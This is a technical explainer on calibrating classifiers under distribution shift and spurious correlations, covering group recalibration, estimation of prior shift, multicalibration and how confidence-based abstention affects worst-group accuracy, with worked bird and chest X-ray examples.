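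Recalibration changes the AUROCs here because each group has its own curve, and both AUROCs compare patients with drains to patients without them. A single rising curve for all patients wouldn't change the order of the scores. The same thing happens in the two-cue example. Before the correction, the predictor from both cues ranks every waterbird on water above every landbird on land, which gives an AUROC of 1, and every waterbird on land below every landbird on water, which gives an AUROC of 0. After the correction, both AUROCs are 0.90.

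Kina and Petersen conclude that the DenseNet's internal representation still contained the signs of disease, and that its final layers were the main problem. Recalibration also beat last-layer retraining (DFR). For the other two networks, which were pretrained and had frozen image encoders, the misaligned AUROC ended up well above the aligned one, so the correction probably went too far. The CheXpert test set has only 100 X-rays, split evenly among the four combinations of disease and drain. With 25 sick and 25 healthy patients, an AUROC of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.07.

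The aligned AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73, so the repair would worsen predictions in a hospital where drains were still associated with the disease as they were in training. It also requires knowing at prediction time whether a drain is present. CheXpert has no such labels, so Kina and Petersen trained a drain detector and kept only the X-rays with scores in the top or bottom tenth. A hospital would also have to handle the X-rays on which the detector was uncertain.

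They point out that the reference share of sick patients doesn't matter for their purpose, since one can convert scores from any share to any other. It does matter to a doctor who reads a score as a probability, because the doctor needs the share among current patients with and without drains.

### Estimating the new proportions from unlabelled images

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study shifts of exactly this kind, in which the share of positive cases changes within each group but the cases with a given label and group look the same as before. They prove that the true and false positive rates within each group then stay the same, whatever the classifier. The share of cases that it flags as positive changes, however, and anyone can measure that share without labels:

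share flagged = π′_a · TPR_a + (1 − π′_a) · FPR_a

Here TPR_a is the true positive rate, the share of positive cases flagged in group a, and FPR_a is the false positive rate. Labelled training data provide both rates, so one can solve for π′_a:

π′_a = (share flagged − FPR_a) / (TPR_a − FPR_a)

Among birds on land, a rule that flags duck shapes catches 90% of waterbirds and wrongly flags 10% of other birds. It flags 14% of birds on land in training and 50% in the new region, so the estimated share of waterbirds among birds on land in the new region is (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 50%. With 200 unlabelled photographs of birds on land, this estimate has a standard error of about 4.4 points. An error of that size would change the corrected probability that a duck-shaped bird on land is a waterbird from 90% to about 88% or 91%, depending on the direction of the error.

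Another method, expectation maximisation (EM), uses the scores directly. It corrects them using a guess at the new share, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats. For birds on land in the example, the guesses are 5%, 16%, 33%, 43% and 48%, and they approach 50%.

EM relies heavily on calibrated scores. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), which tests EM on systems that choose from a list of labels, notes that with a miscalibrated model, EM doesn't converge on the true proportions even with unlimited data. The paper therefore treats the correction as something to test, with no guarantee that it works. It also notes that a label with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero because EM only rescales probabilities.

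EM's estimate can be far off even when a check by background finds nothing wrong. Suppose a classifier relies too little on shape, giving duck-shaped birds on land a 10% probability of being waterbirds and other birds on land 4.2%. Its average score on land is the correct 5%. But the two scores are so close that, if they were right, no mix of waterbirds and landbirds could make half the birds on land duck-shaped, as they now are. EM's estimate of the waterbird share therefore keeps rising towards 100%. Solving for the share from the true and false positive rates still gives 50%, because those rates come from labelled data instead of the classifier's own probabilities. If the rates are available, that method is safer, and a large disagreement between the two estimates is a sign of miscalibration.

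Neither method works with the background-only classifier. It gives all birds on land the same score, so its true and false positive rates on land are equal and the formula divides by zero. EM returns the share it started with.

Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, give general conditions under which unlabelled data determine the shift. They divide the features into group features x₁, such as the background, and other features x₂, such as the shape, and assume that the distribution of x₂ for a given label and x₁ doesn't change. They then model how much more common each combination of label y and group features has become as exp(α_y + β_y · x₁). It follows that

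new log-odds − old log-odds = (α₁ − α₀) + (β₁ − β₀) · x₁

The difference is zero under covariate shift. Under ordinary label shift, where only the overall class proportions change, it is the same for all inputs. In the bird example, it is ln 19 ≈ 2.94 on land and −2.94 on water.

The conditions require that the true probability of a label never reaches 0 or 1, and that it varies with x₂ at enough values of x₁. For example, if x₁ is one of two backgrounds and x₂ is a shape, the shape must be informative about the label on both backgrounds.

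1. Fit a logistic regression on the labelled training data to get g(x), the probability of a waterbird.
2. Choose the α and β values that best explain which inputs come from training and which from deployment. The model predicts that an input becomes more common by the factor (1 − g) · exp(α₀ + β₀x₁) + g · exp(α₁ + β₁x₁).

For duck-shaped birds on land, g is 0.321. Landbirds on land have become 0.526 times as common and waterbirds on land 10 times as common, so the share of images showing duck-shaped birds on land is predicted to grow by a factor of 0.679 × 0.526 + 0.321 × 10 = 3.57. This matches the observed rise from 7% to 25%, which can be measured without labels.

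Cheng and colleagues report that the method outperformed existing methods in simulations and improved classification accuracy on a partly artificial version of Waterbirds. The method also depends on g being correct, and a logistic regression can be wrong in the same ways as any other classifier. Using a recalibrated network for g would be a sensible check.

### Universal adaptability

Kim, Kern and others showed in 2022 that multicalibration can protect against some shifts without any data from the new population, and called this property universal adaptability. According to the summary by Wu and colleagues, a predictor that is multicalibrated on the training population stays calibrated after a covariate shift if the group class includes the density ratio w(x), which is how many times as common input x is in the new population as in the training population.

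The reason is that an average over the new population equals a weighted average over the old one. If p is the true probability of a waterbird and f the score, then

E_new[p(x) − f(x)] = E_old[w(x) · (p(x) − f(x))]

and multicalibration with w as one of its groups makes the right-hand side zero at every score level. When the editor raises the share of conflicting images from 14% to 50%, w is 3.57 for these images and 0.58 for the rest. Any such w is a combination of two group indicators, one for conflicts and one for agreement. A predictor that is calibrated on both groups at every score level therefore stays calibrated for every share of conflicts, and nobody needs to know the new share in advance.

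Small errors grow with the ratio. If each group's violation is at most 0.02 in training, the gap after the editor's selection could be as large as 0.02 × (3.57 + 0.58), or about 8 points.

Wu and colleagues extend the result from calibration to accuracy. With a rich enough class, a multicalibrated predictor's squared error is within 3γ of the best possible in every covariate-shifted population. This requires the multicalibration error, an average of squared violations, to be at most γ⁶ / (256m²), where m is the number of different scores. For γ = 0.05 and ten scores, that is about 6 × 10⁻¹³. No calibration set could confirm an error that small, so the theorem doesn't help to choose a tolerance.

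None of this covers the new region, where the background becomes uninformative. Waterbirds on land become 10 times as common and landbirds on land 0.53 times as common, so the ratio of new to old frequency depends on the label as well as the input. Groups defined by the cues can't represent that ratio, which is why the predictor calibrated on all four combinations of cues still failed.

### Groups that depend on inputs and labels

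Wu and colleagues therefore let the grouping functions depend on both the input and the label. If the class contains the density ratio for every population that might occur, and the multicalibration error is at most α, then in each of those populations the predictor's squared error satisfies

error ≤ (lowest error from any relabelling of its scores) + 2√α

With α = 0.0001, relabelling the scores could improve the squared error by at most 0.02. The guarantee applies only to the predictor's own scores. A predictor that always outputs 50% satisfies the guarantee perfectly as long as the two kinds of bird stay equally common, so we still need to look for the most accurate predictor that satisfies it.

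In the two-cue example, only two predictors are calibrated in every region. The true probability for each combination of shape and background changes with the background's reliability, so no combination can have its own score. A predictor must give the same score to combinations whose changes cancel. Pooling the two backgrounds for each shape gives the shape-only classifier, which reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time in every region. The other predictor answers 50% everywhere.

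Setting the background's reliability to 50% in the odds correction also produces the shape-only classifier, so 50% is a reasonable default for someone who has a good predictor from both cues but doesn't know the new proportions. This default lowers accuracy by 5 points if the background is as reliable as in training, and it prevents the 34-point gap if the background is uninformative.

Wu and colleagues also prove that the functions on which a predictor is multicalibrated form a linear space, so a predictor multicalibrated for two density ratios is also multicalibrated for every weighted combination of them. The weights can be negative, which allows extrapolation. Suppose the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time at one site and 80% at another. The population in which it does so 50% of the time is three times the second minus twice the first, because 3 × 80 − 2 × 95 = 50.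 A predictor that is exactly calibrated at both sites is therefore calibrated in this third population, although it resembles neither site. Extrapolation magnifies errors, so a violation of 0.01 at a score level at each site could become 0.05.

The MC-Pseudolabel algorithm produces such a predictor through a series of ordinary regressions. In the reported experiments, it outperformed existing methods at estimating poverty and predicting incomes and power consumption when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed.

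### Calibration in several training environments

In practice, the density ratios come from data collected in several places. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) had already proposed, in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, checking calibration separately in each environment, such as each hospital. If patients with a score of 90% are ill 85% of the time in one hospital and 95% in another, the features behind that score predict illness differently in the two hospitals. They treat this as a sign of a spurious correlation. They prove that a classifier calibrated in every training environment has the same relation between score and outcome in all of them. Conversely, if that relation is the same in every environment, a single relabelling of the scores calibrates the classifier in all of them.

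The main theorem of "On Calibration and Out-of-Domain Generalization" gives conditions under which calibration in several environments removes a spurious cue. The features must follow a normal distribution for each label, the classifier must be linear in them, and the overall share of positive cases must be the same in every environment. If d features have an unstable relation to the label, a classifier that is calibrated in more than 2d environments then gives all of those features zero weight. The environments must also differ enough from one another, but almost all sets of environments do.

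Calibration in two environments doesn't guarantee that a classifier ignores a spurious feature, even when there is only one such feature. Let μ be the difference between the feature's averages for the two labels and σ² its variance for a given label. A logistic classifier with a nonzero weight w on the feature can be calibrated in every environment only if μ − wσ² is the same in all of them. If μ and σ² are 2 and 1 in one hospital and 3 and 2 in another, a weight of 1 meets this condition because both differences equal 1, so the classifier can be calibrated in both hospitals while relying on the spurious feature. Adding a third hospital with values of 2.5 and 1 rules this out, because no nonzero weight meets the condition in all three.

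The theorem is hard to apply to large networks because it requires so many environments. If 100 features of a network's last layer carried information about the background, it would require more than 200. A second theorem, for regression where some features cause the outcome and others result from it, also requires more environments as the number of features grows.

Wald and colleagues suggest three ways to use the idea. The simplest is to train several models and choose the one with the lowest average ECE across the training environments. Another is to fit one isotonic regression to all environments together, which can't help a classifier whose scores reflect only the background. The most demanding is to add a penalty for miscalibration in each environment to the training loss. They report that these methods significantly improved performance in unseen environments on four datasets from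 WILDS, a benchmark of real shifts between places such as hospitals. They also report success on Colored MNIST, in which the colour of a handwritten digit is a spurious cue.

Both theory and practice depend on training environments in which the cue's reliability differs. If the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time at every training site, a classifier that uses only the background is perfectly calibrated at all of them, however many there are.

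The assumption of a constant share of positive cases also matters. If only 20% of the birds in a new region are waterbirds, a duck shape means a waterbird 69% of the time, so even the shape-only classifier's 90% estimate is too high. Multiplying its odds for "waterbird" by the ratio of new to old class odds, here 0.25, corrects this. The correction requires only the overall share of waterbirds, not information about backgrounds.

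## Abstaining when confidence is low

Some classifiers answer only when their confidence reaches a threshold and pass the remaining cases to a person. The share of cases a classifier answers is its coverage, and its accuracy on those cases is its selective accuracy. Abstaining can fail to prevent errors when a classifier relies on a spurious cue, because the classifier is often confident in cases where the cue points to the wrong answer.

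### What a threshold promises

If a classifier is calibrated and answers only when its confidence is 90% or more, at least 90% of its answers overall are right, because their accuracy equals their average confidence. But far fewer may be right in a group where the classifier is overconfident.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which studies language models that moderate online content, bases the threshold on the cost of an undetected error and the cost of a human review. If the reviewer is always right, answering with a probability p of being correct costs (1 − p) · c_mis on average, and a review costs c_rev. The classifier should therefore answer when

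p > 1 − c_rev / c_mis

A 90% threshold suits a task in which one wrong answer is as bad as ten reviews. The table shows the results of applying this threshold to 1,000 images from the two-cue example, counting each wrong answer as ten reviews.

| Predictor | Background is right | Images answered | Wrong answers | Confidence on answers | Selective accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
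| Background only | 95% (training) | 1,000 | 50 | 95% | 95% | 500 |
| Both cues | 95% (training) | 860 | 5 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 190 |
| Background only | 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 95% | 50% | 5,000 |
| Both cues | 50% | 500 | 50 | 99.4% | 90% | 1,000 |

The background-only classifier never abstains, because its confidence is always 95%. The predictor that uses both cues abstains when they conflict. This removes 45 of its 50 errors but requires 140 reviews.

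When the background becomes uninformative, the cues agree in only half the images. On that half, the predictor that uses both cues still has 99.4% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, so its error rate is about 17 times what its confidence implies. Abstaining still helps, because the predictor would be only 50% accurate if it answered for every image. But the total cost is now the same as having a person review every image.

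### Selective accuracy in the worst group

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that abstaining can make a classifier less accurate on the groups that need help most. They trained networks in the standard way on five datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments and CheXpert-device. In CivilComments, the spurious cue was a mention of Christianity. CheXpert-device is a set of chest X-rays in which support devices such as chest drains were correlated with pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. Its smallest group, patients with an effusion but no device, matters most to doctors because these patients may be undiagnosed and untreated.

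As the threshold rose, average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but worst-group accuracy did not always follow:

- On CelebA it fell. The more confident the network was on portraits in the worst group, the more often it was wrong.
- On Waterbirds, CivilComments and CheXpert-device it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI it rose slowly. Going from full to 50% coverage raised the worst group from 65% to 75% and the next worst from 77% to 95%.

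These results use the softmax probability as confidence. Jones and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off and assigns higher confidence to predictions whose probability varies less between runs. The patterns were similar, but the fall on Waterbirds was more pronounced.

### Margin distributions

To explain these patterns, Jones and colleagues put confidence on a scale that starts at zero for a probability of 50%:

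c = ½ · log(p / (1 − p))

They define the margin of a case as c if the prediction is correct and −c if it is wrong. With a threshold τ on this scale, the classifier is right on cases with margins of at least τ, wrong on those at −τ or below, and abstains in between. If F is the cumulative distribution of the margins, selective accuracy is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

The next table shows three invented groups whose margins follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is τ = 1, which corresponds to 88% confidence.

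| Average margin | Accuracy at full coverage | Coverage at the threshold | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 37.5% | 17.8% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 33.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 52.3% | 95.6% |

Jones and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for symmetric distributions whose cumulative distribution is log-concave (its logarithm curves downward) up to the mean. Normal distributions meet the condition. As the threshold rises, selective accuracy rises steadily if full-coverage accuracy is at least 50% and falls steadily otherwise. In a group centred below zero, most of the confident predictions are wrong, so removing the less confident ones lowers accuracy. This fits CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was below 50% at full coverage. The result does not cover Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, whose worst groups had accuracy above 50% but lopsided distributions with a long tail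 of confident mistakes.

### The group-agnostic reference

Abstaining below a confidence threshold can raise accuracy in every group and still widen the accuracy gaps between groups. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compare each classifier with a group-agnostic reference that makes the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions but spreads its abstentions evenly over the groups.

Suppose the group with an average margin of 0.25 makes up 10% of cases and the group with an average of 1 makes up the rest. At τ = 1, the classifier keeps 58% of all its correct predictions and 17% of its wrong ones. The reference keeps those same fractions within each group, so its accuracy in the smaller group is

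0.599 × 0.58 / (0.599 × 0.58 + 0.401 × 0.17) = 84%

The actual classifier reaches only 68% there. Jones and colleagues prove that if two groups have log-concave margin distributions of the same shape, one shifted to the left of the other, the classifier never beats the reference on the worse group.

In general, a classifier can beat the reference at every threshold only if the worse group has enough low-confidence predictions for a low threshold to remove. If both groups are more than 50% accurate, the ratio of the worse group's margin density at zero to the better group's must be at least the ratio of their error rates. In the example, the worse group has 2.5 times the error rate but only 1.6 times the density at zero. On all five real datasets, the classifiers did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group.

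Networks trained with Group DRO did much better. Their accuracy at full coverage was more even across groups, and their worst-group accuracy rose consistently as coverage fell, at close to the reference rate. Small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Group DRO's probabilities may still need recalibrating before predictions at a 90% confidence threshold are right about 90% of the time.

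These groups depend on the true label, so a falling curve doesn't prove that a classifier is badly calibrated. Suppose the shape in the two-cue example is 97% reliable. Among 10,000 images, the best predictor from both cues is right on 485 of the 500 with misleading backgrounds, but with only 63% confidence because the cues conflict. With a 90% threshold, it abstains on those 485 and answers the other 15 wrongly, so its accuracy on the images it answers in this group falls from 97% to 0%. Yet it is perfectly calibrated on every group that one can recognise from the cues. A classifier that uses only the shape would answer all 500 and get 485 right, but it would lose the information the background provides about the other images.

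### Why good calibration is not enough

Abstaining is useful only if confidence separates the cases a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. The background-only classifier is calibrated over all training images, but it gives them all the same confidence. With any confidence threshold, it answers either every image or none, and abstaining at random would leave its accuracy at 95%.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how well a classifier abstains by comparing it with an ideal one that has the same accuracy but abstains on its wrong predictions first. If accuracy at full coverage is a, the ideal selective accuracy at coverage c is 100% when c ≤ a and a/c when c > a. At 86% coverage, the ideal for the background-only classifier is 100%. Random abstention falls 5 points short of it, and the predictor from both cues falls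 0.6 points short.

A recalibration method that preserves the order of the confidences can't reduce this shortfall, because at any given coverage the classifier answers the same cases as before, only with a different threshold. Temperature scaling can reorder cases when there are more than two classes, but only slightly. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that it improved ECE but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall the most. The shortfall grew as test images moved further from the training data.

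Fitting separate temperatures for examples where the cues agree and examples where they conflict changes how examples rank by confidence, so a 90% threshold then works as well for the background-only classifier as for the predictor that uses both cues.

### Uneven coverage

Abstaining can also burden a group by sending too many of its cases to a person. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that deferring uncertain cases can widen disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. In the two-cue example, the predictor that uses both cues abstains on 90% of the images with misleading backgrounds and on 10% of the other images.

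Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three vision-language models on Waterbirds without further training. These models classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird". The paper used two confidence scores: the top class's logit minus the runner-up's, which ranks two-class predictions exactly as softmax confidence does, and the top class's logit alone. The coverage gap is overall coverage minus coverage in the least-answered group, at a target coverage of 80%.

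| Model | Score | Coverage gap (points) | Error rate on all answers | Error rate on answers, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | lead | 13.3 | 9.8% | 28.1% |
| OpenAI CLIP | top logit | 4.2 | 12.2% | 26.1% |
| LAION CLIP | lead | 22.0 | 7.3% | 25.7% |
| LAION CLIP | top logit | 4.0 | 9.2% | 25.4% |
| SigLIP | lead | 15.6 | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| SigLIP | top logit | 6.2 | 3.0% | 7.1% |

The top logit spread abstentions more evenly but let through more errors overall, and its effect on the worst group was too small to distinguish from random variation. Adding random noise to the lead also evens out coverage, so Sahoo and colleagues used it as a baseline. The top logit beat this baseline on Waterbirds. On NICO++, which shows everyday objects in six kinds of setting, the top logit raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points, and for OpenAI CLIP it did no better than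 the baseline.

Language models show similar differences across languages. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 short user requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial services that return a probability for every listed answer. With a threshold of 0.9, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna automatically handled 59% of requests in English, but only 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Lower accuracy explains only part of this gap. Among requests that a service classified correctly in both English and the other language, it handled the English version 9 to 12 percentage points more often on average. For gpt-6-luna, each language's ECE was within 1.8 points of the ECE for English, so comparing ECEs would not have revealed the problem. Translating the requests into English first cut the difference in coverage to about 1 point.

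Asking a language model to apply the threshold itself adds another source of error. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a confidence threshold for answering. When the model's confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 53.5%, though it should have answered at any threshold below 80%. Comparing the confidence with the threshold in ordinary code is safer.

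### Thresholds for each group

A separate threshold for each group can correct uneven errors if the group can be identified at prediction time. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this on 1,172 science questions, with a limit of 10% wrong answers. They set the thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then evaluated them on a mixture that was half hard. A single threshold exceeded the limit in 47% of 500 random splits for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. With separate thresholds, neither model exceeded it in any split.

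Defining difficulty by the model's own confidence could have exaggerated the effect. With another model's confidence instead, a single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of splits, and separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%. A stricter method, designed to guarantee the limit for all groups at once, cut Qwen's coverage from 85% to 48%.

Setting a threshold for each group takes many labels. Yao and colleagues chose a threshold for each language that kept the error rate among the answers to 5% on half the data. On the other half, the error rate exceeded 5% about half the time, as one would expect from thresholds set right at the limit. Coverage was also 17 to 19 points higher for English than for the average language.

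Certifying a threshold requires showing that a sample would be unlikely to contain so few errors if the true error rate were above the limit. With an error rate of 10%, the chance of no errors in n answers is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 29. If the sample contains one error, 46 answers are needed, and with two errors, 61. A calibration set of 200 images from the two-cue example has only 28 with conflicting cues, which is too few to certify any threshold for them.

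### Comparing the options

Recalibrating each group and then applying a common threshold is the same as setting a separate threshold for each group on the original confidence. With temperatures of 3.94 for conflicting cues and 0.57 for agreeing cues, a 90% threshold after recalibration corresponds to original confidences of 99.98% and 77.8%. The next table shows the results of each option for the background-only classifier on 1,000 images, with groups in their training proportions. Each group threshold allows errors in at most 10% of that group's answers.

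| Method | Images answered | Selective accuracy | Conflicting images answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 90% threshold | 1,000 | 95% | 140 |
| Separate thresholds for land and water | 1,000 | 95% | 140 |
| One temperature, then 90% | 1,000 | 95% | 140 |
| Separate thresholds for agreeing and conflicting cues | 860 | 99.4% | 0 |
| Separate temperatures for agreeing and conflicting cues, then 90% | 860 | 99.4% | 0 |
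| The same temperatures method, with a detector that flags 90% of conflicts and 5% of other images | 831 | 98.9% | 14 |

The choice of groups matters more than the choice between thresholds and temperatures. Recalibration yields probabilities, so the threshold can change with the penalties for errors and abstentions without a new fit. An error limit applies to an average, so low error on easy cases can offset high error on hard ones. The predictor that uses both cues meets a 5% limit over all images without abstaining, although it is wrong on 32% of the images where the cues conflict.

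All of these methods depend on the proportions in the calibration data, so thresholds and temperatures fitted in training would not account for the drop in accuracy where the background is uninformative. After the odds correction, the predictor that uses both cues assigns 90% confidence to every image there, so it answers all of them at a 90% threshold and none at a slightly higher one.

### Checks before relying on a threshold

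1. Plot selective accuracy against coverage for every combination of label and cue. If a curve falls as coverage falls, find out whether the classifier is overconfident there or the images are ambiguous.
2. Compare the worst group with the group-agnostic reference, which needs only the held-out labels and groups.
3. For groups that one can recognise in advance, report coverage, selective accuracy and the share of correct predictions passed to a person, all at the threshold in use.
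4. Give the number of answers behind each figure. Sahoo and colleagues leave out the error rate of any group with fewer than 25.
5. Train an auditor to predict the classifier's mistakes. If it does so better than the classifier's own confidence, a better ordering is available.
6. Recompute the results for other group proportions, including one in which the cue is uninformative.
7. After deployment, have a person check a random sample of the answered cases too, because reviewing only the abstentions never exposes confident mistakes. Where the background is uninformative, 50 such images would contain about 5 errors, whereas 99.4% confidence implies 0.3.
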